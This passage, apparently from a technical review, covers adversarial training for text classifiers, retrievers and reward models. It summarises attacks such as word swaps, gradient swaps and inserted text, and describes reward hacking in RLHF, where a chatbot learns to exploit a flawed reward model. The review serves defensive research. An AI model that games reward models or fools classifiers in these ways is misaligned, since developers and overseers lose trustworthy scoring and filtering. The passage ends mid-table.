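Retraining can cause a milder version of this problem if the attack has a fixed limit. After retraining, BufferSearch needed an average of 81.6 queries instead of 63.0, and TextFooler changed 21.0% of the words in film-review sentences instead of 16.7%. These increases are a real sign of resistance, which could matter against an attacker who can send only a few queries. But a test that stopped at 70 queries would count many slow successes as failures, so the accuracy it reported would depend on the limit as well as the model.

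To fix this, a developer can raise the limit in steps until accuracy under attack stops falling, and can also attack a sample of the seeds with a more thorough method, such as beam search. The attacks on the old and new models need to use the same limits, constraints and test sentences. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may come from the attack rather than the retraining.

### Confidence scores that mislead the attack

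A large budget does not help if the confidence scores that guide the attack barely change. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that models with extreme confidence scores can appear up to three times as robust as ordinary ones while remaining just as easy to fool.

A classifier first computes a raw score l for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities:

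P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature moves the probability of the top label towards 100%, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. Neither changes which label is most probable, so the model's answer to each text stays the same.

Suppose the raw score for "negative" is 4 points higher than the score for "positive". At T = 1, the model's confidence in "negative" is 98.2%. If a replacement narrows the gap to 3 points, confidence falls to 95.3%, and the attack can keep that replacement and add others. At T = 0.1, the confidence is 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ before the replacement and 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ after it. Neural networks usually compute with too few digits to distinguish these values from 1, so the attack registers no change in confidence and may discard the replacement.

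Raina and colleagues measured the effect on DeBERTa models that classified sentences from film reviews. They then removed it by calibrating the models, choosing a temperature that gave the confidence scores a more realistic range.

| Model | Average confidence on unaltered texts | Accuracy under TextFooler | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.08% | 17.8% | not needed |
| The same model at a very low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
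| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD adversarial training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Only the low-temperature model was overconfident by design. DDi is an adversarial training method from image recognition. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence of models trained with it to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales the gradients used to update the model. When they added this step to ordinary training, the resulting model looked almost as robust as the DDi model, although it had never trained on an adversarial example.

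A developer can detect the illusion as follows:

1. Compare the model's average confidence on unaltered and adversarial texts. The ordinary DeBERTa averaged 97% on unaltered texts and 86% on adversarial ones, while the overconfident models stayed above 99.8% on both.
2. Choose the temperature that minimises the average of −ln P(correct label) on labelled validation texts.
3. Run the attack on a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
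4. Give the resulting rewordings to the original model and count the flips.

This calibration removed nearly all of the apparent gain for overconfident models, but it works less well when a model's probabilities are almost equal. At a very high temperature, the ordinary model's accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and calibration lowered it only to 31.5%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack was most effective, which lowered accuracy to 22.0%. This search takes much longer because it requires running the attack again at each temperature. They also made adversarial examples against the ordinary model and tested the DDi model on them, but this exposed fewer of the DDi model's faults than adjusting the temperature did.

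Some gains remain after calibration. Raina and colleagues trained a model on examples from DeepWordBug, and the calibrated model's accuracy under that attack was 37.4%, compared with 20.1% for the ordinary model. DeepWordBug's examples contain misspellings instead of rewordings, but the result shows that adding examples from one attack to the training data can produce real protection against that attack.

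Yoo and Qi do not mention calibrating their models before attacking them again, so this illusion could account for part of the drop in success rate they report. A fixed adversarial test set avoids the problem because the score depends only on the predicted labels.

### A 2025 comparison of defences

Wang and Lin compared eight defences on six datasets. None of the defences adds rewordings to the training data, so their benchmark doesn't test whether that works, but it shows how methods that need less computation perform under the same kind of attack. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler on film-review sentences, and training times for RoBERTa on three of the datasets.

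| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 1× |
| PGD | 12.9% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.1–10.2× |
| FreeLB | 6.7% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 2.2–3.1× |
| TAVAT | 8.3% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 2.6–4.2× |
| Label smoothing | 13.6% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 1.1× |
| High training temperature | 35.3% | 42.4% | 47.8% | 1.0–1.1× |
| High temperature, adjusted per text | 38.1% | 43.4% | 49.4% | 1.1× |

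The methods that perturb embeddings (PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT) gave inconsistent results. PGD, for example, raised BERT's accuracy under attack by nine points but cut DeBERTa's almost in half. Label smoothing, which trains the model to give a little probability to every label instead of 100% to the correct one, did better and took far less computation.

The largest gains came from training at a high temperature, a method Raina and colleagues had proposed. Dividing the raw scores by a large temperature T during training makes the probabilities more equal, so the model has to push the scores further apart to reduce its loss. The wider gap is meant to be harder for an attack to overcome.

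However, widely separated scores also produce extreme confidence if the model later runs at T = 1. Raina and colleagues therefore calibrated their models before attacking them. In their test on film-review sentences, training DeBERTa at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8%. Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10 and report 47.8% for DeBERTa, but they describe no calibration before the attack, so some of their gain may be the illusion of robustness that they credit the method with counteracting. The two studies used different temperatures and different versions of DeBERTa, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much of the gain is illusory.

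The advantage was also smaller on tasks where the undefended model did better. With the temperature adjusted for each text, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 47.0% to 56.0% for DeBERTa on a science inference task, and from 58.0% to 63.0% for RoBERTa on questions about everyday social situations.

### Effects on ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training with A2T raised ordinary accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in six of Yoo and Qi's eight combinations and lowered it by 0.1 and 0.4 points in the other two, both for inference. Shao and colleagues' additions raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points. BERT's accuracy fell from 87.9% to 85.9% after training on BufferSearch's examples, and that of Raina and colleagues' model fell by 1.8 points after training on misspellings.

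Most of these changes are too small to interpret. On a test set of 1,000 film-review sentences, a model with 86% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a gain of 0.2 points means little. The results suggest, though, that retraining on rewordings rarely lowers ordinary accuracy by more than about two points.

Morris and colleagues compared training on examples from TextFooler, which filters loosely, with training on examples from TFAdjusted, which filters strictly. On average across five models, TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Wrong labels and ungrammatical sentences among TextFooler's examples could explain the loss. But TextFooler also produced nine times as many examples, so the amount of altered text may also have contributed.

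## Whether protection carries over to other changes and to human writers

Retraining a model on one kind of rewording can stop it from failing on that kind without making it less brittle in general. To check whether it has become less brittle, a developer has to test it on kinds of changes that were absent from its training. If it makes fewer mistakes on those than it did before retraining, the robustness has transferred. If it makes more, retraining has shifted its weak points. If the number stays the same, retraining has fixed only the one fault.

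The result also depends on how much the new changes differ from those used in training. For a model trained on synonyms, a different synonym list is a mild test, and text from a person who may write anything is a much harder one.

### Other ways of swapping words

Yoo and Qi ran new attacks on their A2T-trained models using four methods that had played no part in the training: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and a particle swarm search that takes its substitute words from HowNet. The table shows the attacks' success rates against BERT before and after A2T training.

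| Attack | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences | Inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

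Including the results for RoBERTa, the success rate of the four attacks not used in training fell in 30 of 32 cases. But the falls were always proportionally smaller than the fall for A2T itself, and they were large only on IMDB and, for particle swarm, on Yelp. Many of the others were a point or two, and any one of those could be due to chance. TextFooler draws its substitutes from the same embeddings as A2T, but its looser constraints let it use words that A2T would reject. This may be why training with A2T hardly affected TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentences.

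A fixed adversarial test set would have made retraining look much more effective. On IMDB, the retrained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of the TextFooler rewordings that had fooled the ordinary model, but a new TextFooler attack against it still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Part of the transfer may have little to do with adversarial examples. Training on extra data from SSMBA, which involves no attack, lowered the success rate of A2T-MLM on IMDB from 76.6% to 59.6%, slightly further than training with A2T did (61.7%). SSMBA and A2T-MLM both fill gaps in text with a masked language model, so how closely the added text resembled the attack's seems to have mattered here at least as much as whether an attack chose it. Yoo and Qi report no such comparison for the other four attacks.

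The illusion that Raina and colleagues described could also pass for transfer, since extreme confidence would stall all four attacks in the table.

Training with A2T-MLM gave clearer signs that protecting a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to others. On Yelp, it cut A2T-MLM's success rate against BERT from 47.1% to 27.9%, but TextFooler's rose from 55.9% to 67.7% and PWWS's from 67.9% to 72.2%. Accuracy on unaltered texts from a different source also fell in seven of eight cases. For example, the accuracy of a BERT model trained on film-review sentences fell from 90.6% to 85.3% on Yelp reviews. With A2T, accuracy on such texts rose in six of eight cases, though always by less than one percentage point.

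### Transfer in one direction only

Protection against one attack can carry over to a second without the reverse being true. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, compared Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack with their own, called MHA. MHA edits one word at a time and looks for texts with a high value of

π(x) = LM(x) × C(x),

where LM(x) is the probability of the text according to a language model and C(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label. It accepts a proposed edit from x to x′ with probability

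min(1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x))),

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing that edit. MHA therefore usually accepts edits that raise π and sometimes accepts ones that lower it, which helps it escape from dead ends. One version also uses gradients to choose substitutes.

Zhang and colleagues added examples from each attack to the training data of a small LSTM, trained it again from scratch, and ran all the attacks on IMDB reviews:

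| Examples added | Genetic attack succeeds | MHA succeeds | MHA with gradients succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Genetic | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| MHA | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| MHA with gradients | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

Training on either kind of MHA example protected the model against the genetic attack slightly better than training on the genetic attack's own examples, which gave no protection against MHA. But all the effects were small, and every attack still succeeded on more than 90% of reviews.

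Zhang and colleagues attribute the protection to fluency. They argue that a model can learn to handle clumsy text as a special case without changing how it treats ordinary sentences. The evidence for this is mixed. Three volunteers ranked examples from an inference task by fluency and put those from MHA with gradients last, behind those from the genetic attack. Yet on the film reviews, examples from MHA with gradients gave the most protection against the genetic attack.

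The variety of edits might explain the result as well as fluency does. MHA doesn't require a substitute to resemble the original word, so its examples cover a wider range of changes. This can also make the original label wrong. In one inference example, MHA changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", which no longer follows from a sentence about a man holding a microphone to his mouth. For film reviews, MHA was not allowed to change sentiment words or negations, and volunteers judged nearly all of a sample of 40 to be genuine adversarial examples.

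### From misspellings to synonyms

Misspellings are quicker to generate than good synonyms, so training on them would save time if it gave the same protection. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT classifiers for one ordinary epoch and then four epochs on adversarial examples, either misspellings from DeepWordBug or synonym swaps from TextFooler. They then attacked the classifiers with TextFooler and PWWS.

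| Data | Adversarial training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| | Misspellings | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| | Synonyms | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| | Misspellings | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| | Synonyms | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| News | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
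| | Misspellings | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| | Synonyms | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but the gain was only about an eighth to just over half of the gain from training on synonyms. Even when Dyrmishi and colleagues continued training for up to 20 epochs, with four times as many misspelled examples, accuracy under attack never reached the level that synonyms had achieved in five.

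To find the reason, they examined the classifier's internal representation of each sentence. Misspellings and synonyms moved a sentence in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of about 0.9. But the synonym examples were more spread out, by 72% for positive film reviews, so the misspellings may not have covered all of the vulnerable region. The same study found that unrealistic examples gave complete protection for a detector of malicious network traffic but little or none for a malware detector, so the results for text are a poor guide to other fields.

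Training on TextFooler's examples protected against PWWS much better here than training on A2T's did in Yoo and Qi's tests. On film-review sentences, the figures in the table imply that PWWS's success rate fell from 85% to 66%, while training with A2T lowered it only from 82.1% to 80.4%. TextFooler's loose constraints may be one reason, since they let its examples cover more of the swaps that PWWS makes, including some that change the meaning. But the studies also used different models and training schedules.

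### Edits and inserted text

Synonyms and misspellings both alter words that are already there. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also tested what happens when an attacker inserts new text. They studied three kinds of model that give a text a score instead of a label:

- A retriever turns a search query and millions of passages into embeddings and ranks the passages by their similarity to the query.
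- A reranker reads the query together with each of the top 100 passages and puts them in a better order.
- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, so that developers can train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

Nobody has to judge whether an attack on these models preserved the meaning, because an irrelevant passage should not outrank a relevant one, and an answer that people rejected should not outscore the one they preferred, however the attacker changes the wording. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic and the passage is about trees. After 407 small edits, the retriever ranks the passage first, even though its second half is gibberish, mostly the word "nutural" repeated.

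The altered passage no longer means what it did, so it is not an adversarial rewording. But it is still irrelevant to the query, so the ranking is clearly wrong. Other cases are less clear. When a language model proposed the replacement words, the passage about trees ended with rats craving coffee, which is at least closer to the query.

Tamber and colleagues used five attacks:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
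- Gradient swaps replace tokens, using gradients to find the replacements that raise the score most. The attack is called HotFlip.
- Language-model swaps replace words or tokens with ones that a masked language model considers plausible.
- Sentence insertion adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or a preferred answer, and succeeds if the score rises at all.
- Query insertion copies the search query into an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if the passage then ranks first.

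To train against simple edits, gradient swaps or inserted sentences, they changed each training text in a single step and added a penalty,

w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²,

where s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the altered text x′ scores higher than the original x. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when the irrelevant passage outscores the relevant one. Two other methods perturbed the embeddings with PGD or penalised any difference in score between a text and its paraphrase. The paraphrases came from a language model that had instructions to keep the meaning, not to fool the model under test.

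Tamber and colleagues tested each training method at three strengths and calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness for every combination of method, attack and model. In the table below, a positive number means that stronger training went with more robustness, and 1 means a perfectly consistent trend. The signs for inserted text are reversed from the original paper, which correlates strength with the attack's success.

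| Model and attack | Trained on simple edits | Trained on gradient swaps | Trained with PGD | Trained on inserted text | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever: simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever: gradient swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: language-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever: inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
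| Retriever: inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker: simple edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker: gradient swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker: language-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker: inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reranker: inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
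| Reward model: simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Reward model: gradient swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Reward model: language-model swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Reward model: inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on simple edits or gradient swaps also helped all three models (the retriever, the reranker and the reward model) resist the other kinds of edit. It gave them little protection against inserted text, and rerankers trained more strongly on simple edits tended to resist inserted sentences less. Training on inserted text helped the reward model resist edits, but it helped the retriever only slightly and gave the reranker no useful protection.

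These correlations measure how consistent a trend is, not how large. Training the retriever on simple edits has a correlation of 0.87 with resistance to gradient swaps. At medium strength, however, it raised the average number of swaps needed only from 16 to 20, and the attack still succeeded every time. The next table shows effect sizes for rerankers at medium strength. The first three columns of figures give the average number of edits an attack needed, and the last two give success rates.

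| Training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gradient swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 3.0% |
| PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.3% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.6% |
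| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Training the reranker on inserted text almost eliminated its failures on inserted text but made it slightly easier to fool with edits. Training it on simple edits made it harder to fool with edits but easier to fool with inserted text. At its weakest setting, this training raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 28.9%. Both are examples of shifted brittleness, although the losses are much smaller than the gains.

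Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent results, and Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combined method. These results don't show whether such training protects a model against paraphrases, because none of the five attacks uses paraphrasing.

Combined training gave the broadest protection, but it included four of the five attacks, so most of that breadth is not transfer. Against language-model swaps, the only attack it did not include, the average number of edits needed rose from 88 to 116 for the reranker, from 34 to 44 for the retriever and from 49 to 83 for the reward model, but the attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time. Combined training also raised the retriever's and the reranker's scores on ordinary search tasks by just under one point, while the reward model's ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

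### Comparing models when almost every attack succeeds

Tamber and colleagues deliberately let the editing attacks search very extensively. At each of up to 512 steps, a beam search tested 256 altered versions and kept the best 16. Most models eventually failed, so success rates alone would understate the effect of training. The number of edits is more informative, because a model that fails after 263 edits is harder to fool than one that fails after 63. Failed attacks are counted as 512 edits.

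A smaller budget would have made the training look far more effective. For a retriever with the strongest training on simple edits, the success rates were:

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Retrained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 8 beams with 8 versions each | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 16 beams with 16 versions each | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Retraining seems to have removed almost nine tenths of the failures with the smaller search and about a fifth with the larger one. High success rates may also hide some progress in Yoo and Qi's results for TextFooler on inference, where the rate fell from 97.5% to 92.2% but the work an attacker has to do could have increased by more.

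### Larger models

Making a model larger does not reliably provide the protection that adversarial training fails to give. Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs of answers and, to their knowledge, no adversarial examples. The table gives success rates, with the average number of edits in brackets.

| Parameters | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
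|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.5% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.0% |

The mid-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was the easiest to fool with an inserted sentence. Three models from one family are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them are small by 2026 standards.

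Tamber and colleagues' own reward model, given the combined training, failed after an average of 276 simple edits, 272 gradient swaps or 83 language-model swaps. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, built on the same Llama model, did better on all three without adversarial training, probably because it had learned from far more ordinary data. It did worse on inserted sentences (0.6% against 0.03%). If the test prompts were the same, a large amount of ordinary data protected the model against edits at least as well as adversarial training on a small dataset did.

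### Attackers that learn during training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and training adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If the reward model mistakenly gives high scores to some kind of poor answer, training pushes the chatbot to write more answers of that kind, which researchers call reward hacking. The chatbot is in effect an attacker, and because it can write anything, the reward model has to withstand changes that its adversarial training never included.

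Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with an ordinary reward model and with each of two robust ones, which had received combined adversarial training. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. With the lower of two penalties for drifting from the original chatbot, it picked the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 42.6%. With the higher penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The chatbots trained with robust reward models also tended to drift less from the original.

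The difference is small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction we would expect if protection carried over. Some of it could be due to the medium-strength reward model's slightly higher accuracy on standard tests (67.8% against 66.9%). But the high-strength version was only 0.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one and produced a chatbot about as good as the medium-strength version did, so robustness probably contributed. Tamber and colleagues infer the reduction in reward hacking from these preferences and the smaller drift. They did not count answers that exploited the reward model, and the judge was a language model.

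In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of machine-written text alongside an attacker that learns to fool it. The attacker estimates which words matter most to the detector, replaces them one by one until the detector fails, and then restores any word it didn't need to change. Both models update in the same training step, so the detector trains on harder examples as it improves. Across ten kinds of text alteration and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 5.53%, 0.67 percentage points lower than with the best earlier defence.

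That protection is broad, though only slightly better than existing methods offered. The task also suits adversarial training unusually well, because a machine-written text is still machine-written after a few words are swapped, so its label stays correct even when the meaning changes. But the attacker alters only machine-written texts, so the detector could learn to treat any odd wording as a sign of a machine, and a low attack success rate on those texts would not reveal this. The toxicity detectors that Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues retrained on toxic attacks alone developed a similar fault and flagged more harmless texts.

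### Training on imitations of human attacks

Human attackers are not limited to a list of edits, and they learn from one another's successes. In the Adversarial NLI dataset (ANLI), people read a short passage and wrote a statement about it, trying to make a model misjudge whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. They did this in three rounds, against stronger models each time.

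In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) took a BERT model trained on ordinary inference data and the 16,946 human attacks from round 1, trained it further on artificial attacks, and tested it on all three rounds. Two of their methods imitate those human attacks. In direct imitation, a language model called T5 learns to write a statement from a passage and a label. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steers each word towards the intended label. Guided imitation tends to remix old phrases. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

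| Further training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Guided imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

The best accuracies on the two unseen rounds were 43.4%, from guided imitation, and 40.2%, from direct imitation. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which swap words without learning from human patterns, lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 but raised it slightly on round 3. Imitating ordinary inference data instead of human attacks also worked much worse, so the human patterns seem to have mattered.

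The gains are substantial, but they start from a very low level. Before the extra training, the model did no better on rounds 2 and 3 than random guessing among three labels, which is right about a third of the time. The model also lost accuracy on ordinary data from SNLI, where it had scored 90% before any training on human attacks. Its accuracy there fell from 82% to 74% with direct imitation and to 75% with guided imitation. The extra training therefore partly shifted the model's weak points from adversarial statements to ordinary ones.

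The model trained on TextFooler's examples fell to 13% on SNLI, far worse than guessing, so something went badly wrong in its training. Such training does not always have this effect, since Dyrmishi and colleagues' classifiers lost at most about three points of ordinary accuracy after four epochs of training on TextFooler's examples. Sinha and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that training on word swaps did not help against human writers, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

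The benefit was smaller in a second test, on hate speech. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On two later rounds of human attacks, guided imitation raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79, with standard errors of about 0.02. Direct imitation did not raise AUC in either round.

### Why success rate and clean labels did not predict usefulness

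In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, neither how often an attack fooled the model nor how often its labels were correct showed which training data was most useful. Developers often judge attacks by these two measures. The researchers checked the labels of 100 examples from each method by hand and counted successes only among correctly labelled examples.

| Method | Labels correct | Correctly labelled examples that fool the model | Accuracy on round 2 after training |
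|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| Guided imitation | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

A high attack success rate shows that the model fails on these examples, but not that people would write anything like them. For example, TextFooler changed "started out as a teacher" to "commenced out as a teacher". A model can learn to handle such phrases and still misjudge a well-written statement that requires careful reading.

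Clean labels are similarly limited, because a correctly labelled example helps little if it teaches the model nothing about later attacks. A collection with many wrong labels can still contain many relevant examples. Sinha and colleagues call their findings surprising and say they need more work to explain. With so few methods to compare, none of the correlations between these measures and later accuracy was statistically significant.

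Better labels can help a great deal within a single method. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had a language model write questions about Wikipedia passages in the style of questions that people had written to fool earlier models. Six question-answering models then answered each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept it. Otherwise, they used an answer that at least two models agreed on, or discarded the question if there was none. This cleaning raised the F1 score of a model trained only on the generated questions from about 47% to 59% on questions that people had written to fool BERT.

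### Letting people attack the retrained model

Sinha and colleagues used a fixed test set of human-written attacks, whose writers had targeted other models and never saw the retrained ones. Bartolo and colleagues had crowd workers write new attacks against live models. They randomly assigned each worker to one of four models and paid 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents for every valid question that the model got wrong. An expert checked the questions that appeared to fool the model. The table gives the share of questions that succeeded, averaged over workers.

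| Training data | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (SQuAD) | 20.7% |
| The same, plus human adversarial questions | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 314,811 artificial questions | 8.8% |
| The same, plus a further 1.5 million artificial questions | 12.3% |

Adding the first set of artificial questions halved the workers' success rate at fooling the model. Because the workers could adapt to the model, this is stronger evidence of reduced brittleness than a fixed test could provide. The model's scores also improved on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets, with no large loss on the remaining three.

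Adding more artificial questions to the training data made the model easier for people to fool, although its scores on fixed sets of adversarial questions barely changed. A developer who tested only on the fixed sets would have had no reason to prefer the smaller training set.

The artificial questions were new rather than reworded, so the result does not show that training on paraphrases would protect a model from people trying to fool it. The live test also did not include a model trained on the same number of artificial questions in an ordinary style, so some of the improvement may have come from training on 300,000 extra questions, whatever their style.

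## Whether retrained models overlook changes that do alter the meaning

A retrained model could pass most of the tests described so far by changing its predictions less often in general, which would reduce oversensitivity but increase overstability.

### One review and two edits

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, give an example in which a BERT classifier reads a short film review and two edited versions of it:

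| Text | Correct label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller | Negative | Negative |
| creepy but lastly unsatisfying thriller | Negative | Positive |
| creepy but ultimately satisfying thriller | Positive | Negative |

This classifier had both faults before any adversarial training. Training on the "lastly" version with the label "negative" should correct the second prediction. From that example, the model could learn only that "lastly" can replace "ultimately", or it could learn to answer "negative" for any text that closely resembles the original, including the "satisfying" version. Ordinary training data does little to discourage the broader lesson, because it contains few pairs of texts that differ by one word and have different labels.

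An edit that reverses a sentence's meaning can be smaller than one that preserves it. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" takes two single-character changes, while changing "ultimately" to "lastly" takes six, though both edits replace one word. Similarity scores from sentence embeddings don't reliably separate the two kinds of edit either, since antonym swaps often score as high as synonym swaps.

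### The general argument, from images

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the problem for any measure of distance. They call a measure aligned with the correct labels if, for every input x, every input x₁ with the same label is closer than every input x₂ with a different label:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

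Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its answer for every change up to a distance ε. If the distance measure isn't aligned, no ε works for every input. In the review, a limit of one character change excludes "lastly", so the model may still fail on it. A limit of six includes "lastly" but also "satisfying", where keeping the old answer is a mistake.

A better similarity measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, so a perfect similarity filter for rewordings could also serve as a perfect classifier.

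One study used images of handwritten digits. One of its models had been proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change up to a certain size. A researcher edited 50 images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. The model's labels matched those of human labellers on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was valid, but it applied to the original labels, which no longer fitted most of the images. Among adversarially trained models, those trained against larger changes matched human labels less often.

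The review shows that the first premise, a misaligned distance, carries over to text. The second premise, that models are trained against every change within a limit, carries over only in part. The digit models were trained this way, at least approximately, as are text models that use certified training or perturbed embeddings. Training on individual rewordings covers only the texts that an attack found. Measurements are needed to tell whether a model generalises from those texts to antonyms.

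### Synonym training and antonym swaps

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether retrained models overlook changes that alter the meaning, using BERT and RoBERTa on natural language inference and on recognising duplicate Quora questions. They trained the models with SAFER, which replaces random words with synonyms at every training step, without searching for replacements that fool the model.

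They then ran two attacks. The synonym attack could change any number of words and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack changed one word and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In a pair of questions about how analog and digital systems differ, the antonym attack replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of them, and an ordinary BERT still called the pair duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

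Each cell below gives the synonym attack's success rate, then the antonym attack's. The last row is for a remedy that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Training | BERT, inference | RoBERTa, inference | BERT, duplicates | RoBERTa, duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% / 57.5% | 30.9% / 55.9% | 21.2% / 44.9% | 18.9% / 40.5% |
| A2T | 21.7% / 56.5% | 19.8% / 56.8% | 14.7% / 36.3% | 13.0% / 42.4% |
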